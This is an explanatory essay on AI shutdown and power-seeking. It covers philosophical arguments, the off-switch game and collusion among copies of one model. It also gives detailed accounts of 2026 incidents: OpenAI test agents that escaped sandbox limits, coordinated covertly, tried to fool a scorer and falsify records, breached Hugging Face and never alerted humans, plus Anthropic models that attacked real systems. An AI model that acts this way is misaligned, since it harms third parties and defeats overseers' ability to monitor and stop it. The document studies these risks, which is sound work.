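One of Thorstad's objections replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent can wander for ever, counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem shows that most reward functions favour going there. So either there is an easy way to make machines harmless, or a sensible agent would treat the sheep-counting states as much alike, and the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do. The robot at the junction has the same problem. If its designers described shutdown as 98 slightly different states and kept each of the two rooms as a single state, staying on would be best in only 2% of the possible preference orders.

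This seriously weakens the argument based on counting reward functions. It weakens Russell's coffee machine argument much less, because that argument does not depend on counting. The machine has one particular job and cannot do it while switched off, however many ways there are to be switched off.

Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an actual agent by shuffling its goals. He gives the example of an old lady who needs help crossing a road. He values helping her far above robbing her. One can swap the two values on paper, but that does not mean only luck keeps him from being a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to his options does not make him more dangerous. His upbringing shaped his values, and developers likewise train a system towards some goals and away from others. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he complained that the theorems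 leave out the designers. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

Gallow accepts the other side's starting point but finds much less reason than Bostrom did to expect an AI to resist control. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with desires chosen at random from all possible desires. Between any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. When she has more options or makes several decisions in a row, she is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or allow more choices later. For example, suppose she is offered ten prizes, one per day, and the game ends when she takes one. There is only a one-in-ten chance that she likes the first prize best, so she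 will probably wait.

A bias towards later choices can work against survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can choose a safe option that ends the game or a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the roulette, she gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so a Sia with random desires is more likely to pull the trigger than to take the safe option. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. He also warns that "more likely" can still mean unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very few pick either.

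In one of Gallow's examples, an AI called Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be a mistake because it would delay the milk, but Sia would still have a reason to avoid being switched off on the way back from the shop. The case for expecting an AI to resist interruption in the middle of a task is therefore much stronger than the case for expecting it to take over the world, and it doesn't depend on assuming that the AI's desires are random.

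Other philosophers think the critics have gone too far. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but may not predict much, because one often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. Tarsney finds the claim more predictive for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. That would fit Bostrom's pi machine, which changes its behaviour only when its situation changes. In a 2025 reply to critics of their work, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still list the pursuit of power and self-preservation among their reasons to doubt that developers will align AI with human values.

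The critics are right that logic alone cannot show that an AI system with almost any goal would cause a catastrophe. The desires that future systems are likely to have, if any, depend on their training, and Gallow advises finding out by experiment what they are.

### How training could teach a system not to stop

Trained models are not the optimal planners that the theorems describe. Thorstad's 2024 paper explains that training a model with rewards does not necessarily make it want reward. Training software uses the reward as a signal to adjust the model's weights, and the adjusted model may pursue something else or nothing at all. So a model might never reason its way to self-preservation, but it could still learn to behave much as if it had.

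Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on thousands of tasks and rewards it whenever its program passes the tests. During many tasks, a file is missing, a program crashes, or the agent lacks permission for something. The agent often earns a reward by finding a way around the problem, and gets none if it gives up. Training therefore strengthens whatever leads the agent to keep going, across thousands of different obstacles. Now suppose that in the middle of a task, the agent receives a message that the computer will shut down in five minutes. If it has learned to treat anything that stops it from finishing as a problem to solve, it may try to prevent the shutdown. It could do this without any concept of death, because the persistence its developer wanted would be enough.

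Two known faults in training make it more believable that an AI system would resist control. The first is reward hacking. Thorstad describes an agent that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered and was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. The second is learning a goal that fits the training environment but not the world outside it. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and when they later put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. It had come to pursue a step towards the reward for its own sake. An agent might come to pursue staying in operation in the same way, because it has to be operating to get any reward.

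Thorstad doubts that such examples tell us much about advanced systems, because the agents in them were very simple. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counters the old picture of an AI that follows instructions far too literally. But it is poor evidence about how models behave over long tasks, because a model can give the right answer in a short conversation and behave differently six hours into a task. Thorstad accepts in the 2024 paper that understanding a moral reason is different from acting on it, though he puts the burden of proof on those who expect AI systems to do the first without the second.

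Training can also make an agent less likely to resist control. If the developer includes tasks in which someone tells the agent to stop, and rewards it for stopping, the agent may learn not to treat every obstacle as something to overcome. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that, with certain learning methods, an agent learns the same behaviour as if nobody had ever interrupted it. But such training does not guarantee that an agent will obey an unfamiliar kind of stop order from an official it has never dealt with.

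An AI system might resist shutdown because training has made it persist at tasks, or because it has planned to preserve itself. A system that is only persistent should accept a shutdown after its task is done, and a clear instruction that stopping takes priority may be enough to make it stop sooner. A system that plans to protect a long-term goal also has a reason to resist between tasks and to hide its resistance. Researchers can vary these conditions in shutdown experiments on real models to see which explanation fits.

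### The off-switch game

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives three conditions for solving the shutdown problem: people can safely turn the machine off, the machine neither prevents them from doing so nor makes them do it, and it otherwise works well. The second condition is harder to meet than it seems. Early attempts to adjust a machine's goals only made it indifferent to shutdown, so it had no reason to disable its off switch but also no reason to protect it.

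Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got further by making the machine unsure of its goal. In their game, a robot has a plan and wants whatever is best for a particular person. The plan is worth some amount U to that person, who knows what U is. The robot does not. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth E[U] on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
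- It can propose the plan and wait. The person then lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A person who always chooses correctly will allow the plan when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every loss replaced by zero. This is never less than E[U] or 0, so the robot never does worse by waiting. It does strictly better whenever it thinks the plan might be good and might be bad.

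*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the robot's uncertainty as a single probability that the plan is good, which simplifies the calculation. For example, the plan might be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Waiting for the person is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains 4 by leaving its switch alone, because the person switches it off in the 40% of cases in which it would have done harm.

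But people sometimes choose wrongly. Suppose the person does so with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. A good plan then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. If the person errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 5 and is still the better choice. At *e* = 0.4, waiting and acting are both worth 2. If the person errs more often than that, the robot does more good for the person by disabling its switch.

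A robot that is certain of the plan's value learns nothing about it from the person's decision, so it gains nothing by waiting. If it is certain the plan is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10(1 − *e*), where *e* is the person's chance of error. Waiting is therefore worse unless the person never errs. If the robot is certain the plan would do harm, it can switch itself off without waiting.

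The cases in between are the worrying ones. If the robot believes with probability *p* that the plan is good, and *p* is at least a half, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. The robot therefore leaves the decision to the person only if *e*, the person's error rate, is less than 1 − *p*, the probability it gives to the plan being bad. A robot that is 60% confident will wait for a person who is wrong less than 40% of the time, but one that is 99% confident will wait only if the person is wrong less than 1% of the time. A machine that became much better than its overseers at judging its own plans, or merely thought it had, would lose its reason to wait for them.

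Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They also use a more realistic model of human error, in which a person allows a plan of value U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. The person errs less when more is at stake. With β = 10, they would wrongly stop a plan worth 10 about 27% of the time, and one worth 1 about 48% of the time.

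Designers cannot simply make the machine as unsure as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want cannot choose a sensible plan to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the resulting loss grows as the machine has more actions to choose from. In their game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. They acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable its off switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

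A more basic limit is that the robot's goal in the game is already to give the person what they want. If its goal were instead to compute as many digits of pi as possible, it would learn nothing useful from the person's decision and would have no reason to wait for it. The game therefore shows how a well-meaning machine could stay correctable while it learns what people want, but not how to restrain a misaligned one. In a government network, it would also matter whose interests each agent served. An agent working for a hospital might learn a great deal from the hospital's decision to stop it, but very little from an order by a ministry that had never seen its work.

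### Would copies of one model work together?

The theorems and the off-switch game each describe one agent. A network may contain thousands, and many of them may be copies of one model, with the same weights but different instructions. Bostrom suggests that a population of copies might be easier to understand by following its goals than by treating each copy as a separate individual. If a sand-counting agent knows that a hundred others will go on counting, its own shutdown will barely reduce the amount of sand counted, and it may have no reason to resist. It has much more reason to resist the retraining or recall of every copy at once. A government that had easily switched off one agent could therefore be badly wrong to expect the same when it tried to switch off all of them.

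The simplest reason for copies of an AI system to cooperate is a shared goal. If every copy has the goal of getting the sand on Boracay counted, it doesn't matter to any of them which one counts it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme case, in which the weaker of two AI systems with the same goal might destroy itself to leave the stronger in charge.

But identical weights do not guarantee identical goals. Suppose a supermarket and its supplier use copies of one model to negotiate the price of milk. The copies share whatever dispositions training gave them, but one is trying to get a low price and the other a high one. Whether they cooperate depends on whether the model mainly pursues an outcome that all its copies care about or mainly does what each copy's user has asked for. Even copies with a common goal may get in each other's way because they don't know what the others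 are doing, as Hammond and colleagues' self-driving cars did with the ambulance.

Copies with opposed interests might still cooperate because each can predict the other. Imagine that overseers separately question two copies that have each broken a rule. If both stay silent, each gets 3 points. If both report the other, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 4 and the silent one gets 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Whatever the other copy does, a copy earns one point more by reporting.

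Decision theorists disagree about what a copy should do here. Under causal decision theory, a copy considers only what its choice brings about. Its choice has no effect on the other copy's, so each should report, and they end up with 1 point each. Under evidential decision theory, a copy also considers what its choice reveals. Its silence is good evidence that the other copy, running on the same weights, is staying silent too. Let *q* be the probability that both make the same choice. The expected score is then 3*q* for silence and *q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 − 3*q*, for reporting. Silence is better whenever *q* is above two-thirds, which identical copies in near-identical situations might easily reach. Bostrom notes that an agent reasoning in this way might even adopt the good of similar agents as a goal of its own, as evidence that they would do the same for it.

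This unresolved dispute matters for oversight because a developer that uses one copy of a model to watch another relies on the watcher to report what it finds. If the model has learned to reason evidentially, or has a goal that all its copies share, the watcher may not report misconduct by the other copy. If each copy simply does its assigned task, a watcher told to report misconduct should do so, even when the culprit is another copy. *q* also falls as the copies' situations diverge, for example after they have read different files and spent days on different tasks.

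Questioning copies of an AI system separately, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, keeps them from agreeing on a story. This would work less well if the copies were good at guessing what the others would say, since they could still reason alike without exchanging messages.

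## What happened when OpenAI's isolated test agents found one another?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages, although the company had meant each of them to work alone. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. A week after Hugging Face shut them out, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

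Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the events from May to July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July. Two of its authors work for METR, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

### The test

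The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products. During these tests, OpenAI also did not run its software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble.

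Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct access to the internet. It could install software from an internal package store, which all the sandboxes shared.

Many of the tasks were broken. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness, and 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

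About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never planned to release this model. The rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the public one.

### What OpenAI knew before the restart

The first notes date from May, when OpenAI was still training the models. On 12 May, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it left a note in the package store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to write their own. By 26 May, agents had got onto the internet, partly by using information in the notes.

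An internal team observed an agent using the message board at the time, and other agents going online without permission. But the people who later handled the security incident in July did not know about the board or did not realise why it mattered.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the package store. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. Staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued for another week.

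On 4 July, the agents generated so much traffic that the store crashed. When staff investigated the next day, they found an administrator account that no person had created. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then built a new store, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators and told the software's maker about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July.

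Replacing the store was a reasonable response to a break-in, but it did not address the agents' habit of looking for one another. The new store did not contain their notes, but OpenAI had trained the research model while the message board and the unintended internet access were available, and a new store could not remove anything the model had learned from them. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

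People at OpenAI had therefore seen important parts of the problem in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but apparently nobody put them together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, the company accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

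### A coordinator, house rules and volunteers

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that was making no progress on its task noticed that other agents were using the same store. After several hours it concluded that the task was impossible and posted a request for ideas, calling itself PHASEONE10841 after the task. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many expressed excitement at finding the message board, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

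The next morning, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, so it could do far more computing before its run ended. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the newcomer became the board's main coordinator. It decided to delegate work and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator.

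The coordinator did not command the whole group. Even when it was active, it sent only about a tenth of the assignments on the board, and other agents organised most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could "own" a file or a project, and others could post HOLD to ask everyone to wait or VETO to block a plan. In one case, a shared file vanished and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was supposed to. It checked how agents had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent.

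The rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead because nobody had answered. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. After one accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began publishing cryptographic keys so others could check who had written a message.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to help the others. Certain experiments could crash an agent's run or make its task impossible to finish, so the coordinator had recruiters look for agents whose budgets had nearly run out. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. It agreed to go ahead after a recruiter argued that the agent had already spoiled its own chances and that the results could save hundreds of others. Another volunteer tried a dangerous experiment and never reported back, and the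 others warned against repeating it. But the agent that had come up with one type of experiment decided it was too risky for its own score and dropped out minutes before its turn.

This behaviour bears on whether copies of one model would work together. The agents had separate tasks, and most could have benefited from the board without contributing to it. Wijk and colleagues found little sign of this free-riding. But the agents may have contributed without reasoning that copies of the same model would all make the same choice. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it thinks some of them learned to do the same through improvised channels. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also joined in, so cooperation did not require identical weights.

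*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reports an experiment in which one configuration line listing a shared message board was enough to get agents to start coordinating. In the control condition, the board was still running, but the line listed a read-only copy of some files instead. The difference between the two conditions was very unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that agents will use a board than that they will find one, because it pointed the agents to the board, which nobody had done in July.

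### An inspection that did not exist

Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, but did not because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness.

OpenAI's scorer made no such check, but the agents had good reason to expect one. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym, which says that the right flag is not enough. OpenAI's instructions also told them they would fail if they used another method. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the exact wording of these instructions is not public.

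The agents therefore spent days trying to fool an inspection that did not exist. They tried to substitute easier programs for the ones they were supposed to attack, to interfere with the scoring, and to alter the records of their own actions. An agent that had already seen its flag called itself "poisoned", because it thought the scorer would find the flag in its record. Poisoned agents believed they had little left to lose, which helps explain why some of them volunteered for dangerous experiments.

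The two reports differ on how successfully the agents altered their records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all apparently small tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both could be true if the investigators received a different set of records, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

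The agents broke into Hugging Face as part of their effort to fool the scorer. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scoring worked. Earlier accounts gave a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which Hugging Face's investigators reached the same conclusion.

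To compare the motives, Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Getting credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
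| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 in solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, the early accounts had some basis but were incomplete, since most of the agents were interested in both.

The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One noted this in its reasoning, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Another held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. OpenAI also found agents that refused to join, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

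The agents were sometimes inconsistent about ethics. One asked the board for consent to send a researcher a polite email requesting access to some data. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, although both were helping to break into the company that hosted the data.

Wijk and colleagues found only three to six transcripts, out of roughly 1,300, in which an agent considered telling a human, and none of those agents did. Some decided that reporting was not their job, while others saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one.

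### Ten days in July

On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face on the public internet and posted them on the board. Early the next day, it found a flaw that let it read data from the company's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined in, and hundreds dropped other projects to do so. They eventually ran their own commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data.

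Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack. Hugging Face's security software detected it but rated it too low to alert the staff on call, according to the company's investigators, quoted in *Deviant Machines* (2026).

At about 01:30 UTC on Sunday, a large share of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents ended their runs, but do not know what. The attack had already weakened considerably when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on Monday, 13 July. Some of these agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working. One thought the service might be down for maintenance and decided to wait.

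Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July. The company knew that AI agents had carried it out, but not which model they used or who was running them. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff then switched to an open-weight model on their own computers.

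On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Agents were still active in OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

That tool had raised an alert at about noon UTC that day, before the agents read the secrets. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, but still did not connect the activity to Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled some. OpenAI realised at this point that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).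 OpenAI told the public the next day.

Stopping the model everywhere took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work using the research model's family. On 29 July, OpenAI shut down another version it had since found.

### How far to trust the investigation

Most of what the public knows about the agents' reasoning, beyond what OpenAI chose to publish, comes from Wijk and colleagues. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the message board and roughly 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long. They estimate that the transcripts cover just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

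Nobody could read all this in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to protect other agents, but they could not rule it out. The dates and message counts deserve more trust than claims about the test agents' motives because they are easier to check.

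OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It excluded its own safeguards and response, the full extent of the damage, and the events in May and after 13 July. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in a few places marked in the text.

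METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about editing and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. Information about what OpenAI's staff knew and decided comes mostly from the company's own account, much of which is unflattering to it.

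### Was it a loss of control?

Experts began arguing about whether the word "rogue" was accurate soon after the incident became public. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejects the word because the system was given a job, did it and cheated along the way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks it fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, not that the model had developed malicious goals. He adds that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

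The later reports support Hobbhahn. The agents were instructed to use one particular weakness in one program, so they were not simply doing what they had been asked. But there is no sign that they wanted to harm Hugging Face or gain power for its own sake.

This was arguably active loss of control, because the agents worked against measures meant to constrain them. They got around the limits on their internet access, evaded automated security checks at both companies and tried to falsify their records. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Removing the first group of agents would therefore not have secured the system.

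However, the investigators found only rare, weak examples of agents discussing how to hide from people, and the attempts to falsify records were aimed at the scorer. Neither report describes agents resisting shutdown. Some risked ending their own runs to help others, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive. OpenAI's staff were able to stop the runs once they decided to.

OpenAI had failed to constrain the agents, but it could still stop them. For most of the incident it did not, because the people who could have stopped them did not know what was happening or did not think it was serious enough. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the main failures were in sensing and deciding. The incident was a temporary and partial loss of control in which agents actively worked around safeguards. The known damage seems far too small for the incident to rank above a deviation on Stix and colleagues'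 scale.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in November that the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe was close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). The incident is weak evidence about that risk, because the agents were trying to pass a test.

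Their narrow aim is not very reassuring, though, because to pass the test they collected credentials, took over servers and sought administrator access, much as the theory of instrumental goals would predict. Thorstad and Gallow rightly object that an agent does not always pursue something just because it would be useful, but these agents did, perhaps partly because OpenAI had accidentally rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, for example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to copy the original and was rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

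The other reading is that this was mainly a security failure. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that such tests were routine, but that OpenAI should probably have cut this one off from the outside world completely. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that safeguards make a large difference. Its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT.

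OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors after studying this incident, so they might work less well on an unfamiliar one. Someone would still have to act on the alert. On 27 June, staff received a warning, correctly traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and let the run continue.

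## What do other incidents and experiments show?

The break-in at Hugging Face was the largest of many cases in which AI agents went beyond what their operators had approved. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) collects 22 of them from reports dated between January 2025 and late September 2026. It includes a case only if an agent with tools caused, or tried to cause, an effect outside the limits its operator had set, and the developer, the tester, a government body or a regulator described the case first-hand.

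### What the 22 cases have in common

In all but one of the cases, developers or outside testers were training or testing a model. The exception is the coding agent that wiped a company's live database in 2025. The cases therefore provide decent evidence about tests but very little about ordinary use.

According to the reports, the agent carried on in 13 cases when it could have stopped or asked a person. Five reports don't mention stopping. In two of the other four cases, the agent stopped once it recognised that the target was real. These agents were Google's Gemini, which stopped in all three of its intrusions, and an Anthropic research model. In the third case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command for doing so did not work, and it tried seven more times. The fourth case was a designed experiment in which a Claude 4 model contacted regulators and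 the media on its own initiative and without authorisation.

At least six of the agents had tasks they could not complete within their limits. Nine reports don't make clear whether the agent could have succeeded by permitted means, so the real number may be higher.

In 20 of the 22 cases, the agent's surroundings allowed the effect to happen, 19 times because a test environment that should have been closed had an open route to the internet. Some of those 19 also involved an exposed password or a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. The remaining two cases were experiments whose designers had made sure that nothing could leave the sandbox.

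The figure of 20 does not show that barriers usually fail, because people rarely write an incident report about a barrier that held. The cases are also not independent. Going by Bouke's list and Anthropic's own account, at least six came from exercises built by a single testing firm, Irregular, and involved models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. One firm's setup mistakes can therefore look like a pattern across the industry.

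Disclosure is also slow and voluntary. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, but OpenAI did not detect this until 11 August, and the public learned of it on 24 September. Developers may still not know about other cases from the same summer.

### A race between three endings

Bouke's main idea is that an agent's run is a race between three outcomes. At each attempt, the agent may finish the task within its limits, stop safely, or have an effect outside its limits, which Bouke calls an escape. If none of these happens, it tries again. Statisticians call the chances of these outcomes competing hazards, because whichever outcome comes first rules out the others.

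The chance that an agent escapes on any occasion is the chance that it tries something outside its limits multiplied by the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed.

Suppose an agent has an impossible task. On each attempt, it has a 5% chance of trying something forbidden, and the barriers fail to stop it 40% of the time. The chance of an escape is then 0.05 × 0.4, or 2% per attempt. If the agent never gives up, the chance that it escapes within 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Now suppose it also has an 8% chance of stopping safely on each attempt. Stopping is four times as likely as escaping, so no more than about one run in five ends in an escape, however many attempts the operator allows.

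| Chance of an escape within 100 attempts | Agent never stops | Agent has an 8% chance of stopping at each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers fail 40% of the time | 87% | 20% |
| Barriers fail 20% of the time | 63% | 11% |

In this example, an agent's willingness to give up lowers the chance of escape more than doubling the strength of the barriers does. Limiting the number of attempts also helps, since the agent that never stops has only an 18% chance of escaping in its first ten. In practice, the chances of escaping and quitting would change from one attempt to the next. An agent that has hit a barrier might learn from it or become more likely to quit.

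Two experiments in Bouke's collection show why escape attempts and successes need separate counts. In one, a model tried a prohibited action in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In the other, a model tried in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in three (12%). The second model tried more often but met better barriers, so counting only successes would make it look much safer.

None of the 22 incident reports gives the number of failed attempts before one succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how inclined the agents were to break rules. Published tests also have gaps. Bouke examined 102 of them and found that only 26 treated a safe stop as a separate result, while 79 did not distinguish agents that ran out of attempts from agents that failed. Recording safe stops matters because the option to stop can greatly reduce cheating. In ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that no agent can pass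 honestly, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one group of tasks, but on 9% when it could hand the task to a person instead.

Bouke also applies the idea to the Hugging Face incident. Based on OpenAI's figures, a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the agents' message board as one that at least one model had solved. Impossible tasks may provoke misconduct, but they also keep agents running longer, which gives them more chances to misbehave. The figures can't separate the two effects.

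### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own hacking tests. It reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, and disclosed a fourth in September. In each test, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

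- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, in four separate runs. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen outside machines installed it, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security firms that check new packages. The model then used one firm's leaked credentials to get into its live database. The library removed the package within an hour.
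- The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after its attempt to abandon the task had failed.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, mainly because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the internet they had access to as simulated. In September, Anthropic (2026) retracted this description and admitted that it should not have relied so much on Claude's stated beliefs.

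Its researchers had meanwhile shown the output of each step in the original run, on its own, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had concluded this in only about 1% of its steps. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with added hints that the internet was real, Mythos 5 wrote more often that it might be dealing with real systems but behaved much as before. It abandoned its plan only when told outright that the machine it was contacting was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry on in 22% of replays.

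Another replay experiment tested how long the model follows an instruction. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but it stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. These replays began near the points where the model took harmful actions, so a reminder at the start of a task might work better. But the original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and operators would want their instructions to hold for hours.

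Anthropic concluded that the incidents showed reasoning biased towards whatever let the model continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no agents working together, no attempts to hide evidence and no aims beyond the exercises. It considers behaviour like that in the incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

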